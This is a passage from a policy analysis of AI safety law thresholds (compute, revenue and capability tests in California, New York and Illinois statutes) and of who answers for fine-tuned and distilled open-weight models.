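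Models also differ in how much they gain from additional output. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR researchers hypothesized in December that this could explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss broke from its earlier trend in 2026 but two broad capability indexes did not. If they are right, even an accurate measure of pretraining would leave out a large part of what determines a model's performance.

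### Distillation

Distillation weakens the link in a different way, because the student model benefits from compute that somebody else used to train the teacher. DeepSeek tested this by fine-tuning several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that the teacher, R1, had worked through. One student was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. For comparison, DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the same Qwen model.

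The distilled version scored 72.6 percent on the mathematics competition, the version trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0 percent, and R1 scored 79.8 percent. Alibaba trained its Qwen models of that generation on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the distilled model's original training took at most about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, or 3.5 percent of the threshold.

Distillation also undermines Heim and Koessler's argument that a developer must accept a weaker model to stay below the threshold. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a developer could train a large teacher model, then use it to produce a nearly as capable student with fewer than 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold. A company that trains both models itself still has to exceed the threshold to train the teacher, so the law can apply to it, but a rival that can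 buy access to the teacher doesn't have to train one. The mathematics result may overstate how much a student learns, since a model can match its teacher on one kind of test and be much worse at unfamiliar work.

### Small biological models

Specialized models need less compute because they learn only one kind of data. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, predicts DNA sequences the way a language model predicts text. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion units of DNA. The formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which is 2 percent of the general threshold but 22 times the biological threshold of 10^23 in President Biden's order.

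In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The experiment shows that a model trained with far less than 10^26 operations can have a biological ability that most general-purpose models above that threshold were never built to have. These viruses do not infect people, and the work required expert researchers and a laboratory, so the experiment doesn't show that Evo could help a novice cause mass casualties.

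Heim and Koessler confined their argument to general-purpose models and expected other regulation to partly address the dangers of specialized ones. The state bills have copied their compute filter without adding such rules. A single general compute threshold is close to useless for biology, because it measures the breadth of a model's training more than its ability in that field.

### DeepSeek and the open-weight models of 2026

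DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek put the cost of the final run at $5.6 million, excluding its earlier research and experiments. Both figures are far below SB 1047's compute and cost thresholds. R1, which was built on V3, scored about the same as OpenAI's o1 on the mathematics competition. Epoch AI describes DeepSeek as close behind OpenAI, at least on some benchmarks, with a fraction of the training compute.

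R1 is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than their critics claimed. By Epoch's dating, no model had crossed the 10^26 threshold when o1 came out, so the threshold would not have covered o1 either. Benchmarks also overstated R1's abilities. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. But they find that open models from 2026, such as GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as the leading closed models.

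These newer models still appear to be below the threshold. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Trilogy AI's *The Gap Closes Again*, which also gives the amount of its training data. Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The last row of the table assumes that K3 uses the same share of its parameters per token as V4-Pro and was trained on the same amount of data.

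| Open-weight model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | about 86 billion (assumed) | 33 trillion (assumed) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 17% |

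These estimates cover only pretraining, and heavy reinforcement learning could raise the totals. The K3 figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. But to reach 10^26 on 33 trillion tokens, K3 would have to use about 505 billion parameters per token, almost six times the assumed number.

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its Capabilities Index since January 2026, and its publication *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and dates each open model by when the first closed model reached its score. For hacking and other cyber abilities, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute,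 and Epoch AI gives its own in *Open-weight models*.

| Date of estimate | Abilities tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (Epoch AI) | General | 3 months |
| May 2026 (Epoch AI) | General | 4 months |
| June 2026 (yaroslavvb) | General, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 months |
| August 2026 (Semafor) | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 (Epoch AI) | Cyber, GLM-5.3 only | 6 to 7 months |

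The lag is probably longer in practice. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores. Open models also compare better with closed ones on tests that the open models' developers choose. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

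Even a lag of seven months is short for a law that legislators expect to last for years. Frontier developers still seem to need the most compute to reach a new level of ability first, which supports the original case for using compute as a filter. Other developers then reach that level using less compute than the threshold, partly by copying published methods and training on stronger models' outputs.

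### How many models exceed 10^26

The leading closed developers generally don't disclose their training compute, so any count of models above a compute threshold is an estimate. Epoch AI expected about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the number grows at a constant percentage rate between those dates, it would reach about 106 by the end of 2028. That is above the median forecast of 81 in Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, but well below their 95th percentile of 148.

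Both forecasts depend on uncertain data. When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor the hardware used, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's benchmark performance. These estimates already assume that compute predicts performance, so they cannot be independent evidence for it. The count could also include an efficient model by mistake because of its high scores.

### Dangerous models below the line and harmless ones above it

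There is strong evidence that models trained below the compute threshold can be capable. V4-Pro used about a tenth of the threshold compute, and K3 probably used well under half. In cyber abilities, which have the most direct potential for misuse, GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Users can remove the safeguards from all of these models. Whether the models are dangerous depends on how much harm they enable beyond what people could already do, but a legislature that considered the closed models of early 2026 dangerous would have to worry about open models with the same abilities.

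It is harder to show that harmless models exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations, since nobody has tested every model above it for dangerous abilities. The best evidence comes from outdated models. Grok-3 was above the threshold in February 2025. Open models lagged closed ones by four months, so the best open models of early 2026 matched closed models from autumn 2025 and had probably overtaken Grok-3. Grok-3 now adds little to what anyone can download, but a fixed threshold still covers it and leaves out V4-Pro. Large video models could be another example if their training ever passes the threshold.

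Lowering the threshold would miss fewer dangerous models but cover more that are not dangerous. A threshold of 10^25 operations would probably cover K3. V4-Pro would fall just short on pretraining alone, although counting its later training might bring it in. Evo 2 would still not be covered. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25, twice as many as above 10^26, and many of the additional models would be well behind the frontier by then.

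## Lines drawn by company size or measured capability

Legislators who doubt that compute indicates how dangerous a model is can base thresholds on the model's performance or its developer's size instead. California has tried both. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models above 10^26 operations and any other model that "can reasonably be expected to have similar performance capabilities" on commonly used benchmarks, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The legislature later dropped the performance clause, and in 2025 it added a revenue test to SB 53.

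### The "similar performance" clause

The clause targeted developers who learn to do more with less compute. If a developer matched a 10^26-operation model with a tenth of the operations, the March text would have given it the same duties as a developer that used the full amount, while a pure compute threshold would have given it none. Developers also could not have avoided the bill by stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations.

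The word "similar" caused difficulty because training methods improve, so what 10^26 operations can achieve depends on the year. The March text still included the words "in 2024", which the committee described in a footnote as left over from earlier drafting. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to remove them. Had they stayed, a court could have read the clause as fixing the standard at 2024 performance. If methods kept improving 1.9 times a year, the rate Patel and Han measured in small models, a developer in 2028 would reach that standard with about 7.7 × 10^24 operations. That run would cost about $15 million at the October 2026 price of $2.74 per chip-hour. Without the year, the standard would presumably have risen as methods improved, and the clause would have covered only models that were unusually efficient for their time.

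Open-source critics objected that the clause would cover small developers who had no reliable way to tell whether it applied to them. They would have had to forecast benchmark scores before training, and the bill did not specify which benchmarks counted or how many a model had to match. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model, for example, nearly matched its much larger teacher model in mathematics but may have been far behind in other areas.

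Coverage also burdened open-weight developers more than closed ones. Before training a covered model, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, and certify that determination under penalty of perjury. It had to account for what outside experts might do by fine-tuning the model. A developer that publishes its weights can't prevent that fine-tuning, so it would have taken a larger legal risk by certifying.

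Legislators removed the clause when they amended the bill, and the final text used only the compute and cost tests. Developers could then check in advance whether the bill covered a model, but efficient models fell outside it.

### Using dangerous abilities as the trigger

A law could also skip general benchmarks and cover any model with a specified dangerous ability. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues against this because researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, especially while a model is still in training. It adds that such a trigger would discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law.

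The second problem depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under the March version of SB 1047, a model was subject to the safeguards unless its developer could rule out hazardous capabilities. This encourages testing, since a developer that doesn't test can't claim the exemption. It also encourages easy tests, which is presumably why the bill denied protection to developers that relied on an unreasonable determination.

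The laws now in force use compute and revenue, not capability, to determine which companies must publish their risk thresholds. These large developers must disclose the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the precautions they take when a model reaches them.

### How SB 53 acquired a revenue line

In early July 2025, SB 53 still defined a "large developer" by compute alone, as anyone who had trained, or started to train, at least one general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. At a July 16 hearing, a committee added a requirement of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to the July analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

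Amendments on September 5 raised the revenue threshold from July's $100 million to $500 million. A compliance cost of $3 million a year would be 3 percent of revenue for a company at the July threshold and 0.6 percent for one at the September threshold. Developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold kept only light duties. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), presents these changes as a response to opponents. The same round of amendments removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

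The amendments also reduced the number of models covered. The July text required a large developer's safety protocol to cover its general-purpose models of any size, although the developer could exclude those that posed no material catastrophic risk if it explained how it chose them. The September text covers only models above 10^26 operations. A company with $10 billion in revenue therefore does not need a framework for a model it trains with 10^25 operations, even if it also trains larger ones.

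These lines may change again. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definitions by January 1, 2027. *Trust but Verify* lists the question of which companies to cover among the design choices California makes as it begins to carry out the law.

New York ended up with the same line, but an earlier text of the RAISE Act in the New York State Senate measured a company by its training costs instead of its revenue. It defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on frontier models in total. Because that total was cumulative, a developer that crossed the threshold would have stayed above it, whereas a company can drop out under a revenue test because revenue is measured anew each year.

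### The three laws side by side

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Illinois statute, calls the three state laws an emerging de facto national standard. They differ mainly in deadlines, fines and audits:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
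| Revenue line for a "large" developer | More than $500 million in the previous year | More than $500 million in the previous year | More than $500 million in the previous year |
| Incident reports (all frontier developers) | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report on each new frontier model | Basic facts from all; risk assessments from large developers | Basic facts from all; risk assessments from large developers | Must summarize risk assessments |
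| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from 2028 |
| Registration and fees for the regulator's costs | None | Large developers | Large developers |
| Independent audit | None | None | Large developers, yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Private right to sue under the law | No | No | No |
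| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

In all three states, a developer must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Smaller frontier developers have light duties. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists what their reports on a new model must contain in New York: a website address, a way to contact the developer, the release date, supported languages and types of output, intended uses, and restrictions on use. None of these items describes the model's dangers. Smaller developers also must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

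Even these duties carry little penalty. The New York State Senate's final text imposes its main fines only on large frontier developers that break the rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the Illinois fines as penalties on large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that failed to report a fatal loss of control would violate New York's law but would not face its main fines.

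### The case for regulating companies

Each of these laws uses revenue only to narrow the group of developers that meet its compute threshold. Under SB 53, for example, most of the requirements apply only to developers that meet both tests (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a test that does not depend on the model. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They chose the figure as an illustration and took no position on how strict the resulting duties should be.

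Ball and Ramakrishnan favor a test based on company spending partly because training compute is hard to define. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, and a compute test has to specify whether the compute used to generate that text counts. It also has to cover training runs that crash and restart from a saved copy, and perhaps one day models that keep learning after release. Two states could settle these questions differently, so a model could count as frontier in one and not in the other. A company's spending is easier for legislators to track, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the group of frontier companies to change much more slowly than the models.

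They also pointed to dangers that rules for individual models would miss, because no single model creates them. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might create a risk by connecting a highly capable agent that has no knowledge of pathogens to a weaker model that does. Or it might run dozens of small models together, each far below the compute threshold.

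American law regulates banks largely as companies and drugs largely as products. A drug usually doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a lapse in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider AI closer to banking, because developers have to keep monitoring their systems and defending them against new attacks. The banking comparison works best for closed models. An open-weight model is more like a drug, because the developer can't change the copies other people hold after it is published.

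A developer could try to avoid a company-based line by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that courts and regulators already disregard such divisions in banking, bankruptcy and labor law, and that so few companies are at the frontier that a sham would be easy to notice. California's and New York's laws address the same problem by adding together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its owner. They do not count the revenue of an investor without control.

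Tests based on revenue and research spending can treat the same company very differently. A start-up with no revenue that spends $1.5 billion on research in a year would be covered under the sample statute, but it would have only the light duties under the state laws, however powerful its model was. A retailer with $50 billion in sales that trained one model just above 10^26 operations would have the full set of duties under the state laws. Revenue is a fair guide to whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors, but a poor guide to how close it is to the frontier. A revenue test also lags behind a company's growth. A lab that earned $50 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028.

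### Small and foreign developers

Any threshold based on size exempts a small lab with a dangerous model. CCIA, a trade association whose members include large technology companies, objected that small entities can build risky models with capabilities similar to those of large developers' models. Its members would benefit from spreading the burden more widely, but the objection doesn't depend on their motives. Newsom had already made the same point when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered (quoted in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*).

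Ball and Ramakrishnan accepted much of this. They wrote that if dangerous abilities spread widely, company-based regulation would still be necessary at the frontier but might not be enough, and they had no very good answer for models behind the frontier. A second company-based scheme might work if only a few firms were involved. Controls on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and probably fail without international cooperation. They most confidently supported investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models.

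The European Union's AI Act partly addresses small but dangerous models. It applies its strictest duties at a lower threshold of 10^25 operations and lets the European AI Office designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. California considered a weaker provision in the July 2025 version of SB 53, which would have required the Attorney General to report to the legislature if smaller or less advanced developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk. Covering those developers would still have required a new law, and the September amendments removed the reporting requirement.

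### Three developers under the different lines

How much the choice of line matters is easiest to see with particular developers. Consider three:

- A closed lab has $10 billion in annual revenue, spends several billion dollars on research and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations.
- A nonprofit receives $200 million a year in grants, trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. On B200 chips at the April 2026 composite price, the computing costs about $137 million.
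- A Chinese lab publishes a model like Kimi K3, trained with an estimated 1.7 × 10^25 operations. At $2.74 per H100 chip-hour, the computing costs about $32 million.

| Line | Closed lab | Nonprofit open lab | Chinese open-weight lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 (10^26 operations or similar performance) | covered | covered | covered |
| SB 1047, final text (10^26 operations and $100 million in computing) | covered | covered | not covered |
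| SB 53, July 2025 amendment (10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue) | covered | covered | not covered |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as enacted | full duties | light duties | not covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample ($1 billion in research spending) | covered | not covered | depends on spending |

The nonprofit's position changes most. SB 1047 would have imposed all of its duties on the nonprofit, but the enacted laws let it publish a model above the compute threshold without a safety framework. The New York text doesn't define revenue, but at $200 million the result is the same whether or not grants count. A university in New York has even fewer duties, because the RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges there when they are engaged in academic research.

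Only the performance clause clearly covers the Chinese lab. K3's published scores rival those of leading closed models, so a regulator could easily have called its performance similar. Revenue doesn't change the other results. Alibaba's sales are far above $500 million, but none of the three state laws covers a model it trains with less than 10^26 operations.

If a Chinese lab crossed the compute threshold, New York's law would apply to a model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Publishing weights probably counts as deployment there, since the definition includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. But New York might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. It also could not fine the American businesses that run the model instead, because according to DWT, companies that only host, license, use or build on someone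 else's model are not frontier developers.

The enacted laws therefore put the heaviest duties on developers that keep the most control over their models, and the lightest on those that cannot withdraw theirs after release. The strongest argument for this is that the best closed models are still ahead of open ones and may be the first to acquire a new dangerous ability. This argument weakens once an open model catches up.

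Outsiders can't easily tell how many companies have the full duties, because most leading developers don't publish their training compute. CSIS counted three models that Epoch AI tracked above 10^26 operations in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It concluded that California's law would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is probably too few, because the law depends on the compute developers actually used, whether or not they published it.

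### Other state and federal lines

Massachusetts S. 2630 copies California's combination of compute and revenue, but Michigan H.B. 4668 uses neither test. CSIS describes the Michigan bill as covering a model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer's models cost more than $100 million in total over the previous 12 months. CSIS reads this as an attempt to reach cheap but capable models such as DeepSeek-R1. K3's estimated $32 million cost is well above the first threshold. Whether its developer meets the second would depend on how much it spent on other models that year, which an American regulator might not be able to find out.

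Illinois HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* introduced by Didech, covers large chatbot providers as well as frontier developers. That makes sense because the bill also aims to protect children, and a chatbot's danger to them depends more on who uses it than on how much compute went into it. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) made the general point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that policies aimed at different risks need different criteria for whom they cover.

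In Congress, a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act uses the $500 million revenue threshold, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. H.R. 9925 comes closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea. According to PolicyRisk's summary, it keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. A higher tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) also has a "very large" tier, and applies its assessments by licensed outside reviewers to developers in that tier. H.R. 9925's low revenue threshold would cover a heavily funded lab soon after it began selling, years before it reached $500 million, though a lab that sold nothing would still fall outside the large tier.

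### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman revived the idea of a line based on measured performance. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before it passes each limit. They suggested perplexity as the measure. None of the state laws above uses such a measure.

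To calculate perplexity, a tester averages the logarithms of the probabilities (p) that the model gave to the correct next words, reverses the sign and undoes the logarithm:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as choosing at random among four options. If the probability rises to one half, perplexity falls to 2.

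A perplexity threshold would have some advantages over a compute threshold. Better data and better algorithms lower perplexity, so an efficient model could not avoid the threshold just because it took little compute to train. Developers can track perplexity during a training run, when dangerous abilities are hard to test. A regulator with a secret sample of text could measure any open-weight model, including one published in China, without the developer's help. The sample would have to stay secret because a developer could otherwise train on it and get a low score that reflected only memorization.

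Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. Both objections are serious. A developer would need to keep perplexity high to stay within a limit, and it could do so by lowering the probabilities its model assigns to its top choices. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.9 and the developer lowers that to 0.6, perplexity rises from about 1.1 to 1.7. The correct word is still the most likely one, so a user who always takes the model's first choice gets the same answers.

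OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar pretraining loss but very different capabilities, so a limit based on loss could miss the difference between them. Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. A limit measured on computer code could not be used to classify Evo 2, which predicts DNA.

Kaplan also warned that a perplexity limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. A developer could stop pretraining at the limit and spend the rest of its computing on rewarding the model for completing tasks. The model might become much better at tasks such as breaking into computer networks while its perplexity hardly changed. SB 53's compute test would at least count the operations used for that reinforcement learning.

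## Who answers for fine-tuned and distilled models

The thresholds described so far apply to a model as its original developer trained it, but many models change afterwards. Companies fine-tune open-weight models for their own products, hobbyists adapt them, and rivals train new models on their outputs. If one of these later models helps someone cause a disaster, a court has to determine whether the law made the original developer, the later model's developer, or nobody responsible for preventing it.

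SB 1047 assigned responsibility according to how much computing the modifier used. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model and took on all the duties of its developer. Someone who used less had no duties under the bill. The bill's supporters treated the smaller modification as a covered model derivative and said that the original developer stayed responsible for it.

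The California Legislature's definition of derivatives also included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies changed in ways other than fine-tuning, such as by being given access to new tools.

### How the line moved during 2024

Early versions of the bill treated any modified copy as a derivative, however extensive the changes. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on LessWrong, objected that the bill had no reasonable test for when a derivative became a new model. An open-weight developer might have been held responsible for a model that someone else had mostly trained.

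*SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the first fix, which set the limit at 25 percent of the compute used to train the original model. A model modified with more compute than that no longer counted as a derivative. Modifiers needed the original figure to apply this test, so the developer had to give them enough information to work it out.

The early text also exempted derivatives from most requirements without specifying that someone else had to own them. A developer could have copied its own model to different hardware and claimed the exemption, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The committee's June amendments made developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives, and replaced the 25 percent limit with a limit of 3 × 10^25 operations.

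Amendments in August added the $10 million floor. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presented it as further protection for open-source developers. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Only the legislature could change the floor, as with the $100 million test.

### Three modifiers

Suppose the nonprofit from the earlier example trains its model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and publishes it, and three other parties fine-tune it. These three rent chips at $2 per chip-hour, and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

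| Modifier | Operations used | Modifier's duties under SB 1047 | Who answers for the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, $50,000 | 3.6 × 10^22 | None | The nonprofit, according to the bill's supporters |
| Company, $20 million | 1.4 × 10^25 | None | The nonprofit |
| Company, $60 million | 4.3 × 10^25 | All of a developer's duties | The company |

At this price, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 21 million chip-hours and cost about $42 million. Any run that meets the compute test therefore easily meets the cost test. The $10 million floor would matter only if the price fell below $0.48 per chip-hour.

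The $20 million company shows why both tests matter. It spends twice the cost floor but does less than half of the required operations, so it is not a developer. The short summary in thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* gives $10 million as the dividing line, which would wrongly make this company responsible. The guide mentions the compute test later, but predicts that 3 × 10^25 operations would cost less than $10 million by January 2027. That now looks unlikely, since those operations cost $57 million at the October 2026 price of $2.74 per H100 chip-hour. Even on B200 chips using 8-bit arithmetic, they cost $17 million at the April composite price.

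The $60 million company would have had to meet all of the bill's pre-training requirements before it started fine-tuning. The nonprofit would still have had some responsibility for the result, because its own protocol would have had to describe how its tests dealt with the risk of someone using its model to create another covered model in a dangerous way.

The Government Operations Agency would have had the power to reset compute thresholds. If it had lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations, the $20 million company would have become a developer. The hobbyist would have stayed exempt at any compute threshold because of the $10 million floor.

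Each modifier counted only its own fine-tuning. Calvin explained that an open model may already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release, so a later modifier could not be expected to know the total. If two unconnected companies had fine-tuned the same model one after the other, spending $25 million each, they would together have used 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Neither would have been a developer, yet the nonprofit could have argued that the model was past the limit for derivatives. Companies that split a run on purpose would have been less likely to avoid developer status, because the bill defined a "person" to include a group "acting in concert", and Calvin expected courts to see through such arrangements anyway.

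### The clause that leaves out cheap fine-tunes

The hobbyist's row in the table is based on what supporters said about the bill, because the final wording suggests the opposite. The California Legislature defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which", as the developer reasonably assesses it, exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this covers the $20 million company's version but not the hobbyist's. The other parts of the definition don't clearly cover the hobbyist's version either, since it is not an unmodified copy and the clause on other modifications covers every kind except fine-tuning.

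On that reading, the nonprofit would have had duties for a few expensive fine-tunes but not for the thousands of cheap ones. Probably nobody intended this. The June version had no cost condition, and Foley & Lardner (2024) described the July text as covering every copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. In August, the legislature apparently added the same $10 million phrase to two definitions. The phrase protects small modifiers in the definition of a covered model, but in the definition of a derivative it also removes their models from the original developer's responsibility. The drafters could have avoided this by covering fine-tunes below either the compute or the cost limit.

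Lawyers and commentators who summarized the final bill did not mention this gap. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) repeated the clause with its cost condition. Pillsbury left the condition out and listed any fine-tuned covered model as a derivative. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* likewise defined a derivative as any copy or modified version. The gap therefore rests only on a reading of the bill's words, and because Newsom vetoed the bill, no court had to decide whether that reading was right.

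A court could still have treated the hobbyist's version as a covered model in its own right, with the nonprofit as its developer, because its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Courts would also have had to interpret the bill liberally to achieve its purposes. But a developer facing a large penalty would have replied that the legislature had specifically defined fine-tuned derivatives and that this model did not meet the definition.

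### The objection that developers can't control strangers

Open-source developers objected to being liable at all for other people's versions of their models. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, complained that developers might be liable for uses "over which they have no control". It argued that a developer could not foresee, let alone block, every harmful use of its model, and that the person who intended the harm should be liable instead.

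The shutdown requirement caused the most alarm. If a developer had to be able to turn off every copy of its model, it could never publish the weights. An early amendment excluded copies received under a license that was not discretionary or separately negotiated, such as an ordinary open-source license. The Chamber found this exclusion insufficient and too hard to interpret. The committee then changed the duty to cover derivatives only if the developer controlled them, and the final text applied the same limit to the covered model itself.

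By the end, several of the bill's duties stopped where the developer's control stopped, but others did not:

| Developer's duty under the final SB 1047 | Copies the developer controls | Strangers' copies and derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Protect against theft and unsafe modification | Yes | No |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Report safety incidents | Yes | No |
| Test for risks from later modifications | Yes | Yes |
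| Take reasonable care to put safeguards in place before release | Yes | Yes |
| Hold back the release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | Yes |

One shutdown duty could still have affected copies run by other people. The operator of a large computing cluster would have needed the ability to shut down resources that a major customer was using to train or run models. If someone ran a modified open-weight model on rented computing at that scale, the cloud company would have needed a way to stop it, even though the nonprofit did not. Neither could have shut down a copy on someone's own machines.

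The control objection was therefore wrong about shutdown in the final bill. thezvi called the rule a special exception for open models and regretted it on safety grounds. The bill's supporters also pointed out that the developer was responsible only for harm that its own conduct had caused or materially enabled, so it was not automatically responsible for a stranger's crime.

The objection is stronger against the duties in the lower half of the table. A developer that publishes weights has to judge, before release, what thousands of unknown people might do to them, and it can test only some of the possible modifications. A developer of a closed model can offer fine-tuning on its own servers and inspect the results.

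Ending responsibility at the first modification would solve that problem, but it could lead developers to release models that are expected to do far more harm than they earn. Release B from the earlier example would earn its developer $50 million and has an expected marginal harm of $600 million. Suppose $30 million of this harm comes from the model as published and $570 million from modified versions. If the developer answers only for the published version, it compares $50 million with $30 million and releases the model. The modifiers would face the rest of the liability, but most of them could not pay it. thezvi made a similar legal argument that letting any modification end responsibility would amount to having no rules for open models, because a developer could add safeguards that anybody can easily undo.

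The same reasoning can also lead a developer to withhold a release that society would want. If release A's $100 million of expected harm came mostly from modified versions, a developer that had to pay for all of it would hold the model back. SB 1047 required only reasonable care, but a ruling that depended on strangers' behavior would have been even harder to predict.

### Whether the modifier's compute tracks the danger it adds

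The committee's analysts doubted that 3 × 10^25 operations was a sensible threshold for transferring responsibility for a model. They compared it with the small amount of training needed to alter one. OpenAI told its customers that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee estimated to be about 200,000 tokens. According to a leaked and possibly unreliable specification, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

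The threshold is very high by this standard. With 3 × 10^25 operations, a developer could train a 405-billion-parameter model, the size of Llama 3.1, on about 12 trillion more tokens. The hobbyist's $50,000 would pay for about 15 billion tokens, 74,000 times the number in the committee's comparison. The committee concluded that it was unclear whether an original developer could guarantee a model's safety against everything a modifier might do below the threshold.

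A small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards and can also add a lot of ability. At the chip speed above, DeepSeek's work to turn V3 into R1 took about 2.1 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 percent of the fine-tuning threshold. If another company had done the same work on a covered model, that company would have had no duties under SB 1047.

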